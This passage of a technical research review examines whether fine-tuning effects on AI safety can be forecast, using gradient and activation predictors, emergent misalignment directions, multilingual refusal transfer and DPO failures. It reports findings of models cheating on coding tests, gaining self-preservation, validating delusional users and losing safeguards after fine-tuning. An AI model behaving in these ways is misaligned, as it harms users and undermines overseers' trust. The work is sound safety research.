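TracIn deals with changing gradients by adding up their effects at several checkpoints. It still leaves something out, because changing an early step also changes the gradients at every later step. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, account for this as well. They give every training example a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the example is in the data and 0 if it isn't, and treat the final test loss $f$ as a function of these weights. Their method starts at the end of training and works backwards through every step, including Adam's running averages, to find how sensitive the final loss is to each weight. It then predicts

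$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i (w_i - 1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ stands for the full dataset. If an example has a derivative of -0.02, for instance, removing it should raise the test loss by 0.02. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one backward calculation gives predictions for every possible subset of the data.

Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B on instruction data, then repeatedly removed a random 1% of the data and retrained the model. Their method, MAGIC, predicted the resulting test losses with a Spearman correlation of 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. MAGIC also accurately predicted the size of the changes, whereas the other methods were off by at least a factor of ten. MAGIC's predictions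 became less accurate as more data was removed, up to the tested maximum of 20%.

This is strong evidence that a linear prediction can work if it follows the path that training took. But MAGIC needs a completed training run, so it can't give the developer a forecast. Each test example then takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model once. Ilyas and Engstrom also kept the random seed and the order of the data fixed, so their scores don't include the noise that retraining normally adds. Removing 1% of a dataset is also a much smaller change than going from no fine-tuning to a full run.

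The method also requires that training respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and ordinary training often doesn't. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the backward calculation, had to modify training procedures to make them smooth enough. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was often enough to start from a model that had already been trained for a few hundred steps, which may be why the method works well for fine-tuning.

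Long training runs are harder to predict. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the full calculation failed on a model with 86 million parameters because the numbers became too large. Limiting their size let it finish, but its predictions then had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.22 with the results of retraining. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in a model with 152 million parameters. A plain gradient dot product at a single checkpoint scored close to zero, even over these short stretches.

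That last result is a reason to doubt any forecast that uses only the starting gradients, although it comes from much smaller models than developers normally fine-tune. As a compromise, a developer could train briefly, measure the gradients again and update the forecast before continuing.

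## Whether the predictors detect specific transfer or general safety

A predictor can score well without detecting any specific transfer. Many values seem to rise and fall together, as if training mostly made a model safer or less safe overall. A predictor that detects only this overall shift will rank most values correctly, but the developer of the medical-honesty model can't use it to predict whether honesty about code will change more than, say, respect for privacy.

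Suppose a test covers 100 values, half of them related to safety, and training raises every safety value and lowers all the others. A predictor that ranks the safety values above the rest, but orders the values within each half at random, will have an average Spearman correlation of about 0.75 with the measured changes. However, it will do no better than chance at predicting which of two safety values will rise more.

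### Refusals and Olmo's values

Sun and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to predict changes in Olmo's values. They tested Olmo-3-7B after each of five training stages: pretraining, SFT on reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO and reinforcement learning. For each query, a judge model compared Olmo's answer with 14 example answers, which ranged from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each of two competing values. Olmo's values changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, and least during reinforcement learning, perhaps because that stage rewarded only answers that a program could check.

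For the values that rose in SFT and fell in DPO, such as trauma responsiveness and age-appropriateness, the example answers that best expressed the value were often refusals. A model can show respect for intellectual property, for instance, by declining a request. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable example answers that refuse. Among 12 commercial models, the refusal scores often correlated strongly with how a model ranked its values, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A ranking of 265 values could therefore mostly reflect how often a model refuses.

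They then compared three predictors, each of which turns a training example into a vector. The gradient method differentiates the training loss with respect to activations, as in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. For SFT, the activation method uses the same subtraction as projection difference, and for DPO, it compares the chosen response with the rejected one. The third method makes similar comparisons with a text-embedding model, so it uses none of Olmo's internals. Each method predicts the change in a value by taking the dot product of the dataset's average vector and a vector for that value.

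The activation method gave the most consistent results and did best for DPO, though embeddings did best for SFT. For Olmo's own DPO stage, the activation method reached a correlation of 0.741. But Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during this stage came from Olmo refusing less often, and they think their method is "likely just picking up on this simpler latent value". This can easily happen because they computed each value's vector from the example answers in the values test. If those answers are mostly refusals, the vector will partly point towards refusal.

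The drop in refusals itself seems to be real, since Ai2, which develops Olmo, notes that Goodfire's benchmark tests also found it.

The predictors provided some information beyond the refusal scores. They could show whether a given dataset would make a model refuse more or less, which a value's refusal score can't do because it is fixed. Their forecasts also sometimes matched the changes in values more closely than the refusal scores did.

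To remove refusals from the test, the researchers wrote new queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would answer, along with example answers that never refuse. The changes in values still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly. A broader concern with safety therefore seems to underlie the values and to affect even requests the model will answer. Deleting refusals from a test will not remove this general shift.

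The value vectors also shared a large component. Two directions accounted for much of the variation between them, and the researchers interpret these as safe versus unsafe and emotion versus logic. When the researchers kept only the main directions of each vector, the predictions sometimes improved slightly. If the predictors had relied on what distinguishes one safety value from another, the predictions should have become worse.

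Three datasets of bad advice, on finance, medicine and sport, also pointed in nearly the same direction in this simplified space. Llama-3.1-8B models trained on them ended up with similar value rankings. A predictor could therefore forecast all three results correctly even if it couldn't distinguish between the datasets.

The best argument for using the model's activations comes from the results on buggy code. Training on such code lowered some safety-related values, and the activation method predicted this drop moderately well. The embedding method couldn't predict it because the text looked like ordinary coding data. However, the activation method was again detecting a decline in safety.

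### Why opposing examples lose

The activation method can also get the direction of the general shift wrong. HH-Harmless is a set of preference pairs in which the chosen response is the less harmful one. The method predicted that DPO on these pairs would make Olmo safer, but Olmo became less safe, probably because the chosen responses, though safer than the rejected ones, were much less safe than what Olmo would have written.

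Suppose Olmo's own response has a safety projection of 8, the chosen response 4 and the rejected one 2. The method predicts an improvement because the chosen response scores 2 higher than the rejected one. But if training makes the model write more like the chosen response, its projection will fall from 8 towards 4. Comparing the chosen response with the model's own would correctly predict the fall, but it would ignore the rejected response, which also affects DPO. The problem should be smaller when the model being trained has written both responses, because neither is then likely to be far from its usual behaviour.

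In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained one copy of Olmo on 16,000 of its own preference pairs and a second copy on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Swapping the labels exactly reverses the gradient at the start of DPO, so the one-step rule predicts changes of equal size in opposite directions. The activation method makes the same prediction. But the swapped labels caused larger changes, mostly in line with the values' refusal scores, while the original labels caused smaller changes that were harder to predict. The researchers conclude that it is easier to make this model safer than to undo its existing safety training. No predictor that only takes a dot product with the data's average direction can predict this asymmetry.

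Training Olmo on the safer half of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, made it even safer than training on the whole collection. Training on the half that opposed a dataset's overall effect changed the model's values less, and the forecasts were less accurate. A dataset's average direction therefore helps predict the effect of training mainly when the data reinforces a change the model makes easily.

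These results support the researchers' argument for forecasting over attribution. After DPO, Olmo sometimes validated the beliefs of users who seemed to be experiencing psychosis. An activation-based attribution method gave its highest score to a training pair in which the preferred response was compliance, which seems to explain the behaviour. But in the pair with the lowest score, the preferred response was a refusal. Attribution can identify both kinds of example, but it doesn't explain why the refusal examples didn't outweigh the compliance examples.

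There are at least two possible explanations. The test prompt may have resembled the compliant examples more closely, or Olmo may have learned a general habit of being helpful and not refusing. The developer should expect the problem on similar prompts if the first explanation is right, but it could appear almost anywhere if the second is. A forecast has to predict which examples will influence Olmo's response more, so it is a harder test of whether anyone understands what the dataset teaches.

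Sun and colleagues call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations are too simple. Their assessment seems fair, because they have good evidence that activations can reveal a general shift in safety before DPO, but much less evidence that activations can predict how one safety value will change relative to another.

### One direction of misalignment or several

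A general shift would matter more if all misalignment lay along one direction. Soligo and colleagues argued for such a direction in 2025. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Soligo's team extracted a direction from each of several misaligned models and found cosines mostly above 0.8 between them, even though the models had been trained on different datasets.

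Li, Dai and colleagues found similar agreement between datasets that all took the form of ordinary conversation, but not when some of the data was code. These are the average cosines, across layers, between directions from models trained on different data:

| Model | Datasets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice, insecure code | -0.04 |
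| Qwen | Bad medical advice, unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, the unpopular tastes written as code | -0.12 |

The apparent shared direction depends heavily on the form of the data, since bad medical advice had more in common with odd tastes in music than with the same advice rewritten as code. Form also affected the misalignment that training caused, which fell by an average of 52.5% when the researchers changed the format of three datasets but kept their content.

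They also tested whether a misalignment direction from one model could be used to reduce misaligned answers in another. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the part of its activations that lay along its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the part along the direction from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

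If both directions represented the same tendency, removing either should have helped, and if they were unrelated, removing the second should have had little effect. Perhaps the insecure-code direction includes something that restrains the medical model's answers. The result is strong evidence against a universal direction, but because it comes from one model at one layer, it is weak evidence about what the directions represent.

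A draft analysis by Hunter also found several directions when comparing six vectors from misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The two vectors from bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.85, and those from financial and sports advice had a cosine of 0.75. A third group, from models trained on profanity or malicious responses, was at an angle of about 100 degrees to the medical group.

Some of this separation may reflect differences in how researchers trained the models, since Hunter trained both models in the third group. Hunter also found little similarity between the medical and financial vectors, whereas Li, Dai and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 in Olmo. The grouping may therefore depend on the model or on how researchers extract the vectors. Adding Hunter's profanity and malicious vectors to the advice models also made them more misaligned, so two directions that are nearly at right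 angles can still lead to some of the same behaviour.

Behaviour doesn't vary along a single axis from good to bad either. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, SFT for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standardized units and punitiveness by 0.62. SFT for deontological ethics, which judges actions by moral rules, raised self-preservation by 0.57. These effects appeared in all three models tested. Forecasts based on how the corresponding traits correlate in people had a correlation of only about 0.32 with the measured effects. One incorrect forecast was that cooperation training would make models more agreeable and less willing to help with harmful requests.

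### Shared tasks and shared topics

If transfer has some specific structure, it may depend on the topic, the task, or both. The developer is training on medicine and asking whether the training reaches code, so the topic changes. The task may change as well, for example from giving advice to completing a program.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated topic from task by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned models on misaligned answers from one combination at a time, then tested them on all 12. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. Misalignment was usually highest on the task used in training, and it varied less between topics than between tasks. Misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring,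 possibly because both involve telling the user what to do.

One weakness of the natural-language result is that medical and financial questions may be more alike than advice and summarization, so changing the task may be a larger change than changing the topic. The researchers therefore also trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. In these sequences, the topic determines which items tend to follow each other, and the task determines which item the model should return. For one task, the "aligned" answer is the first item that appears only once, and the "misaligned" answer is the first item that repeats.

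They fine-tuned the model on misaligned answers for this task in a single topic. The share of misaligned answers on the same task then rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five topics, including one almost unrelated to the training topic. Among the other tasks, the increase was largest for finding the most frequent item (about 59 to 78 points) and smallest for finding an item that makes up a majority (almost zero). A single general shift towards misalignment would not explain this pattern. They also varied the similarity of topics and tasks in a second artificial dataset, and task similarity again mattered more than topic similarity.

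This agrees with the mathematics experiments by Goudarzi and colleagues, where transfer followed the approach to a problem more than its topic. It suggests that the medical-honesty model's honesty is more likely to carry over to conversations where a programmer asks for advice than to cases where the model writes code on its own. This is only a reasonable guess, because Askin and colleagues tested misalignment, not honesty training.

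Li, Dai and colleagues used activations to predict which prompts training would affect. They averaged the activations on the training prompts and measured each test prompt's distance from this average in the original model. After training on bad advice or insecure code, models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was -0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was only -0.07 in the original models, so the relationship can't be explained simply by some prompts always getting worse answers.

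The correlation of -0.73 overstates how accurate the forecast is for a single prompt. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance and averaged them in groups of up to 20 before computing the correlation, and they reported the result from the best layer. If the relationship is roughly linear, a correlation of about -0.23 across single prompts would be enough to produce -0.73 across groups of 20. Still, a predictor that detected only a general loss of safety would not be expected to distinguish near prompts from distant ones.

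They also argue that emergent misalignment isn't just the adoption of an evil persona. When they told the original models to be evil, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was only -0.08, compared with -0.75 for models trained on insecure code. But the correlation under the evil prompt varied widely between models. For Olmo, it was -0.66 with the prompt and -0.65 after training, so this measure couldn't distinguish the two.

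### Separating safety from general ability

Some predictors and defences are based on the assumption that safety has its own directions, separate from those a model uses to learn anything else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the directions that accounted for most of the difference. Then they fine-tuned aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in these directions.

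Neither update was concentrated in these directions, but the part that lay in them changed behaviour more than an equally large part in random directions. It made the mathematics update more useful and the harmful update more harmful. The model therefore seems to be sensitive to any training in these directions, rather than the directions representing safety in particular. The same could be true of the sensitive directions in Springer and colleagues' account of how safety declines.

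The researchers next trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 74% to 81%, but also raised the average harmfulness rating from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the main alignment directions from the update reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random directions, but lowered accuracy more. The same tests on models that had received only safety training led to the same conclusion.

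They also compared whole subspaces, or sets of directions. The update from harmful data overlapped more with the update from mathematics than with the one from alignment training. Similarly, the activations from two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics prompts.

Like FisherSketch, these comparisons ignore sign, so an update and its reverse would overlap completely. A signed measure such as the gradient cosine could still distinguish training that strengthens safety from training that weakens it. Two sets of prompts can also vary along mostly the same directions and still differ consistently in their average position. The results are a serious problem for defences that delete a fixed set of "safety directions". For predictors, they mainly make a high score harder to interpret, because it may mean only that the data will have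 a large general effect on the model.

### Testing for specific transfer

A fair test would first subtract the changes that a general shift can explain. Suppose training on medical honesty raises honesty about code by 12 percentage points. The same training raises scores across all values by an average of 6 points, other training runs raise honesty about code by an average of 5, and the average change across all runs and values is 2. The general effects predict a rise of $6 + 5 - 2 = 9$ points, which leaves 3 points of specific transfer for the predictor to explain.

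The average across other runs accounts for the shift that fine-tuning causes regardless of what the data teaches. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* calls this shift "drift" and reports that it moved Qwen3.5-9B back towards its base model. A predictor could score well on many datasets just by learning which behaviours always drift.

Subtracting averages isn't enough, because a shift towards safety raises some values and lowers others. The evaluator would also need to estimate each value's position on the safe-to-unsafe axis from separate training runs, then subtract the change that this position predicts. Liu and colleagues did not adjust their reported correlation of 0.45 for such an axis. Some variation should remain to be predicted after the adjustment, since three clusters of traits accounted for about half of the variation in side effects in the work on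 drift. Some of the other half is probably noise.

The developer could test this more directly by training one model on honest medical answers and another on medical answers that protect privacy, with the same questions, format and length. Both datasets might make a model safer overall, but a predictor of specific transfer should give honesty about code a higher score for the honesty dataset. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls for controls on response length and on the distribution of the training data, after finding that emergent misalignment was less robust than earlier work suggested. Repeating the comparison with advice and code-completion versions of each dataset would show whether the predictor was responding to honesty or to the task.

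The test questions need similar care. Askin and colleagues found that some prompts leave much more room for a coherent but harmful answer than others, even within one topic and task. For example, an open question about a risky investment leaves more room than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics. If the questions about code leave less room for dishonesty than the medical ones, transfer will look weaker than it is. Questions can also measure the wrong trait. The researchers in the work on drift checked the reference answers for their 24 traits against every other trait's scoring rules and replaced questions that also measured another trait.

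Finally, each question needs several phrasings. Li, Dai and colleagues added random word fragments to the end of eight questions, which barely changed their meaning. The harmfulness of the answers to a question still varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance from the training data barely predicted this variation. A direction fitted to the misaligned models' own answers predicted it better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but a developer can fit that direction only after training.

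## Whether safety spreads by the same rules as misbehaviour

Most tests so far have tracked how harmful behaviour spreads, but the developer of the medical-honesty model wants to know how far a good trait will spread. The same predictors should in principle work for both, because the one-step rule applies to any two tasks. But a finished assistant already refuses most harmful requests, so safety training has less room to change it than harmful training does. However, the flipped-preference experiment on Olmo suggested that at least one model moves more easily towards safety than away from it.

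Mukherjee and colleagues found one of the clearest rules for how harm spreads. When they fine-tuned all of a model's layers, the learning rate, weight decay and length of training affected how much unsafe advice the model gave, but the rates on the training topic and on a new topic stayed close to one line on their transformed scale. A line fitted to four of their five models predicted the rates in the fifth with a median $R^2$ of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. They tested only these two unwanted traits, and only with SFT, so the developer would first have to check whether honesty follows such a line.

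### Safety training in one language

Translation is a fairly clean test of how far safety training reaches, because it changes the language of a question but keeps its content. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, all in English. They then gave each model about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations per prompt. For mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama-3-8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. This drop was proportionally smaller, probably because they trained only a small adapter on the larger models.

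They traced the effect in mGPT to 36 neurons that promote toxic words in several languages. English DPO made these neurons less active in the other languages too, and manually reducing their activity cut average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) later reported that a small set of shared neurons similarly strengthens or weakens safety in general across languages.

If safety spreads through shared representations, it should reach the languages that a model represents most like English. Li, Yong and Bach tested this by measuring how often mGPT's representation of a translated sentence could be used to find its English counterpart, using 200 toxic prompts. This accuracy correlated with the percentage fall in toxicity at 0.73. Romance and Germanic languages did best on both measures, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls in toxicity.

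A developer could make this measurement before training. However, with fewer than 20 languages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, and related languages aren't independent cases. The four languages with the smallest falls also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so the measure may partly reflect how well the model handles each language.

Harm seems to follow a similar rule. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* describes fine-tuning Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English data and testing it in eight languages. Misalignment spread to all eight, more strongly in languages whose representations overlapped more with a shared misalignment direction. This is the best evidence that one kind of predictor works for both safety and harm, but the two studies measured overlap differently. Comparing matching sentences requires no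 knowledge of the trait, while finding a misalignment direction usually requires a model that is already misaligned.

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* changes the overlap directly by adding a term to the training loss that makes a model's representations of the same prompt in different languages point the same way. With this method, safety training worked better across languages. This is evidence that overlap helps cause the improvement rather than only correlating with it, although the method also trains on prompts in the other languages, which could help by itself.

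Later tests of refusals are less tidy. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started from two Llama models whose refusals other developers had disabled by removing a single direction from the activations. They then used DPO to teach refusal in English alone or in 12 European languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to harmful responses, averaged over six languages with plenty of training text and six with less:

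| Training data | 8B, more text | 8B, less text | 70B, more text | 70B, less text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training on English alone was nearly enough for the 8B model, and in languages with less text it worked better than training on all 12 languages. In the 70B model it left clear gaps, including a harmful response rate of 19.8% in Slovenian. The multilingual dataset was 12 times as large, which may explain some of the difference at 70B but makes the 8B result more surprising. Both models had also been able to refuse before someone removed that ability. DPO may therefore have restored an existing ability to refuse in several languages, which is probably easier than creating one.

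Geometry can also mislead about refusals. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that in one Qwen model, the similarity between two languages' refusal directions only partly predicted whether one language's direction affected refusals in the other. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) concludes that refusal is independent of language only in some architectures. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that little of the English refusal signal remained in four African languages. Qwen2.5's activations had large dot products with the English direction in every language, but mainly because the activations themselves were large. A developer who compared raw dot products between models would therefore overestimate how much safety carried over in Qwen2.5.

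The size of an internal change is also a poor guide to how much a model's safety will change. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in English and on translations of them into eight other languages. Training in another language often changed the models' representations less than training in English did, but changed their safety more. Some models became more compliant and others refused more. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. The developer should therefore test honesty in every language that users will speak, even if the training data is harmless and the model seems to have changed little.

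### When training on refusals weakens refusals

Safety training can also fail on its own training prompts. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tried to make two fairly safe models refuse more often with DPO. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a refusal always ranked above compliance. But the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B. The likely explanation for Olmo's failure on HH-Harmless doesn't apply here, because the models wrote all the responses themselves.

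The cause lies in the DPO loss, which rewards only the gap between the two responses. As before, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A step of size $s$ on one pair moves the parameters by $s\,c\,(g_w - g_l)$, where $c$ is the positive weight from the DPO influence formula. By the one-step rule, the log-probability of the chosen response then changes by about

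$$s\,c\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

The chosen response therefore becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$.

A simplification turns this condition into one about activations. Because output-layer gradients are products of activations $h$ and errors $e$, the dot product for two word fragments is $(e \cdot e')(h \cdot h')$. Adding this up over all pairs of fragments gives $g_w \cdot g_l$ for that layer. Razin and colleagues found that the weights on the products $h \cdot h'$ are mostly positive, and set them all to 1. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of the activations over the chosen and rejected responses, this leaves the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

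$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

If $H_w = (2, 1)$ and $H_l = (2, 0)$, the score is $4 - 5 = -1$, so the chosen response should become more likely. If the rejected response were twice as long with the same average activations, $H_l$ would be $(4, 0)$ and the score would be $8 - 5 = 3$, so the chosen response should become less likely. Unlike a cosine, the score depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions.

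To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in a public preference dataset, then trained three models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses always fell more in sets with higher scores. Neither the number of edits between the two responses nor the dot product of their final activations predicted this drop. Rejected responses tended to be longer than chosen ones in the high-scoring pairs, so length may explain part of the score's predictive power.

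They therefore adjusted the score for length on the refusal data. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores made refusals more common after DPO, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Training on less data might explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose.

In over 70% of the original pairs, both responses were refusals, and pairs of the same type tended to have high scores. A developer could probably have spotted this problem by reading the data and fixed it by dropping every pair with two refusals. The score would be more useful for honesty, where two answers can differ by degrees and a reader may not see which pairs are too alike.

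CHES also doesn't predict where the lost probability goes. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" on a single prompt reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" gained. DPO shifts probability towards words whose output vectors align with the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", and this subtraction removes much of the negative meaning the two words share. The medical-honesty developer could have the same problem if both answers in a pair admit that the evidence is weak and the lost probability moves to answers that don't.

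### Safety that has to survive later training

The developer of the medical-honesty model would like it to stay honest if a customer fine-tunes it again. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that safety training lasts less well when its data is similar to the customer's data. A simple overlap rule suggests the opposite, because the model would have learned to behave well on that kind of text.

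The experiments used safe models trained from Llama-2, which is now old, so that the safety data could be controlled. Each model was later fine-tuned on one of four datasets: harmful answers, questions asking for lists, general instructions or dialogue summaries. For each dataset, one model was first trained on the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples whose activations were most similar to the dataset's, and another on the same number of least similar examples. After fine-tuning, the model trained on similar safety data gave more harmful responses in 15 of 16 comparisons, by as much as 10.33 percentage points in the headline result.

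The evidence for durability is weaker than that suggests, because some of the models already differed before the later fine-tuning. This table gives the gap in harmful responses, in percentage points, between the models with similar and dissimilar safety data, averaged over the four later datasets:

| Model and number of safety examples | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, 5,000 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
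| 7B, 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 13B, 5,000 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 13B, 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.4 |

The headline figure comes from the 13B model with 5,000 examples, where the average gap didn't grow. In the other settings it grew by two or three points. Judging by the scores, the test probably had about 300 prompts, so a single comparison has a standard error of around four points. The pattern is consistent enough to count against the idea that similar safety data protects a model, but it is only modest evidence that such data makes safety more fragile. Using all 7,700 safety examples mostly worked better than using any subset.

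Hsiung and colleagues think that safety learned from a narrow range of text overfits to it and collapses when later training covers the same range. Gradient geometry offers another explanation. Similar inputs to a layer increase the magnitude of the dot product of two parameter gradients, whether it is positive or negative. If the safety data teaches refusal and the later data teaches compliance, the product will tend to be negative, and similar inputs will make the conflict worse. So similarity predicts how strongly two datasets interact, but the developer needs a signed measure to find out whether they help or interfere with each other. SafeGrad uses such a measure, though only during the later training.

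*An Emergent Mirage* casts doubt on earlier reports that a little good data can quickly realign a model misaligned by harmful training. In its repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the datasets had responses of similar length. Changes in the adapter's representations also didn't consistently track behaviour, so a predictor based on them could count a change in style as a return to safety.

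### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports the broadest transfer of good behaviour so far. The researchers wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations about them in 12 fields. They replaced 5% of a standard training mix with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the traits. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations than a model that had the same amount of standard training, and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

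One of their experiments tests something close to the developer's question. They limited the new conversations to health and tested the model on other subjects, and it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can only pass by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Good behaviour learned from conversations about health can therefore carry over to coding, at least with this kind of training. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations.

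The improvement depended more on the reward than on the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward. A predictor that uses only the prompts would make the same forecast for both runs.

The new model's refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But on questions that both models answered, the new model did better in 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals can't explain all of the gain. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations based on real user data. Because almost everything improved together, a predictor that detected only a general shift towards safety would appear very accurate on these results.

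The trained model also resisted harmful fine-tuning better. The researchers fine-tuned it and a model from before reinforcement learning on bad medical advice. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the trained model lost 0.31 and the earlier model lost 0.35. On a general misalignment test, the trained model lost 0.08 and the earlier model lost 0.36. The bad advice harmed the trained model's medical answers almost as much but spread much less to other behaviour, so the relationship that Mukherjee and colleagues found between topics may depend on a model's previous training. Because the earlier model had no reinforcement learning at all, the resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the beneficial traits.

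No published study seems to test whether gradient or activation predictors can forecast transfer under reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues compared theirs only on SFT and DPO runs. *VSPO* (2026) comes close, but it uses vectors similar to persona vectors to steer GRPO training, not to predict its side effects.

The existing predictors would also need changes. Projection difference compares the training responses with the model's own. At the start of reinforcement learning these are the same, so the score would be zero whatever the reward. A developer could instead sample several responses to each prompt and weight each one's projection by how far its reward is above or below average. Suppose four responses have honesty projections of 2, 3, 5 and 6. If a reward for honesty gives them 0, 0, 1 and 1, the average reward is 0.5 and the average weighted projection is 0.75, which predicts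 more honesty. If a reward for helpfulness gives them 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average weighted projection is zero, which predicts no change in honesty.

Such a score would at least distinguish the two rewards Jagadeesh and colleagues compared. But it could use only responses the starting model already writes. Reinforcement learning can lead a model to strategies it rarely or never used before, such as new ways to cheat on a coding test, and a sample taken before training would probably miss them.
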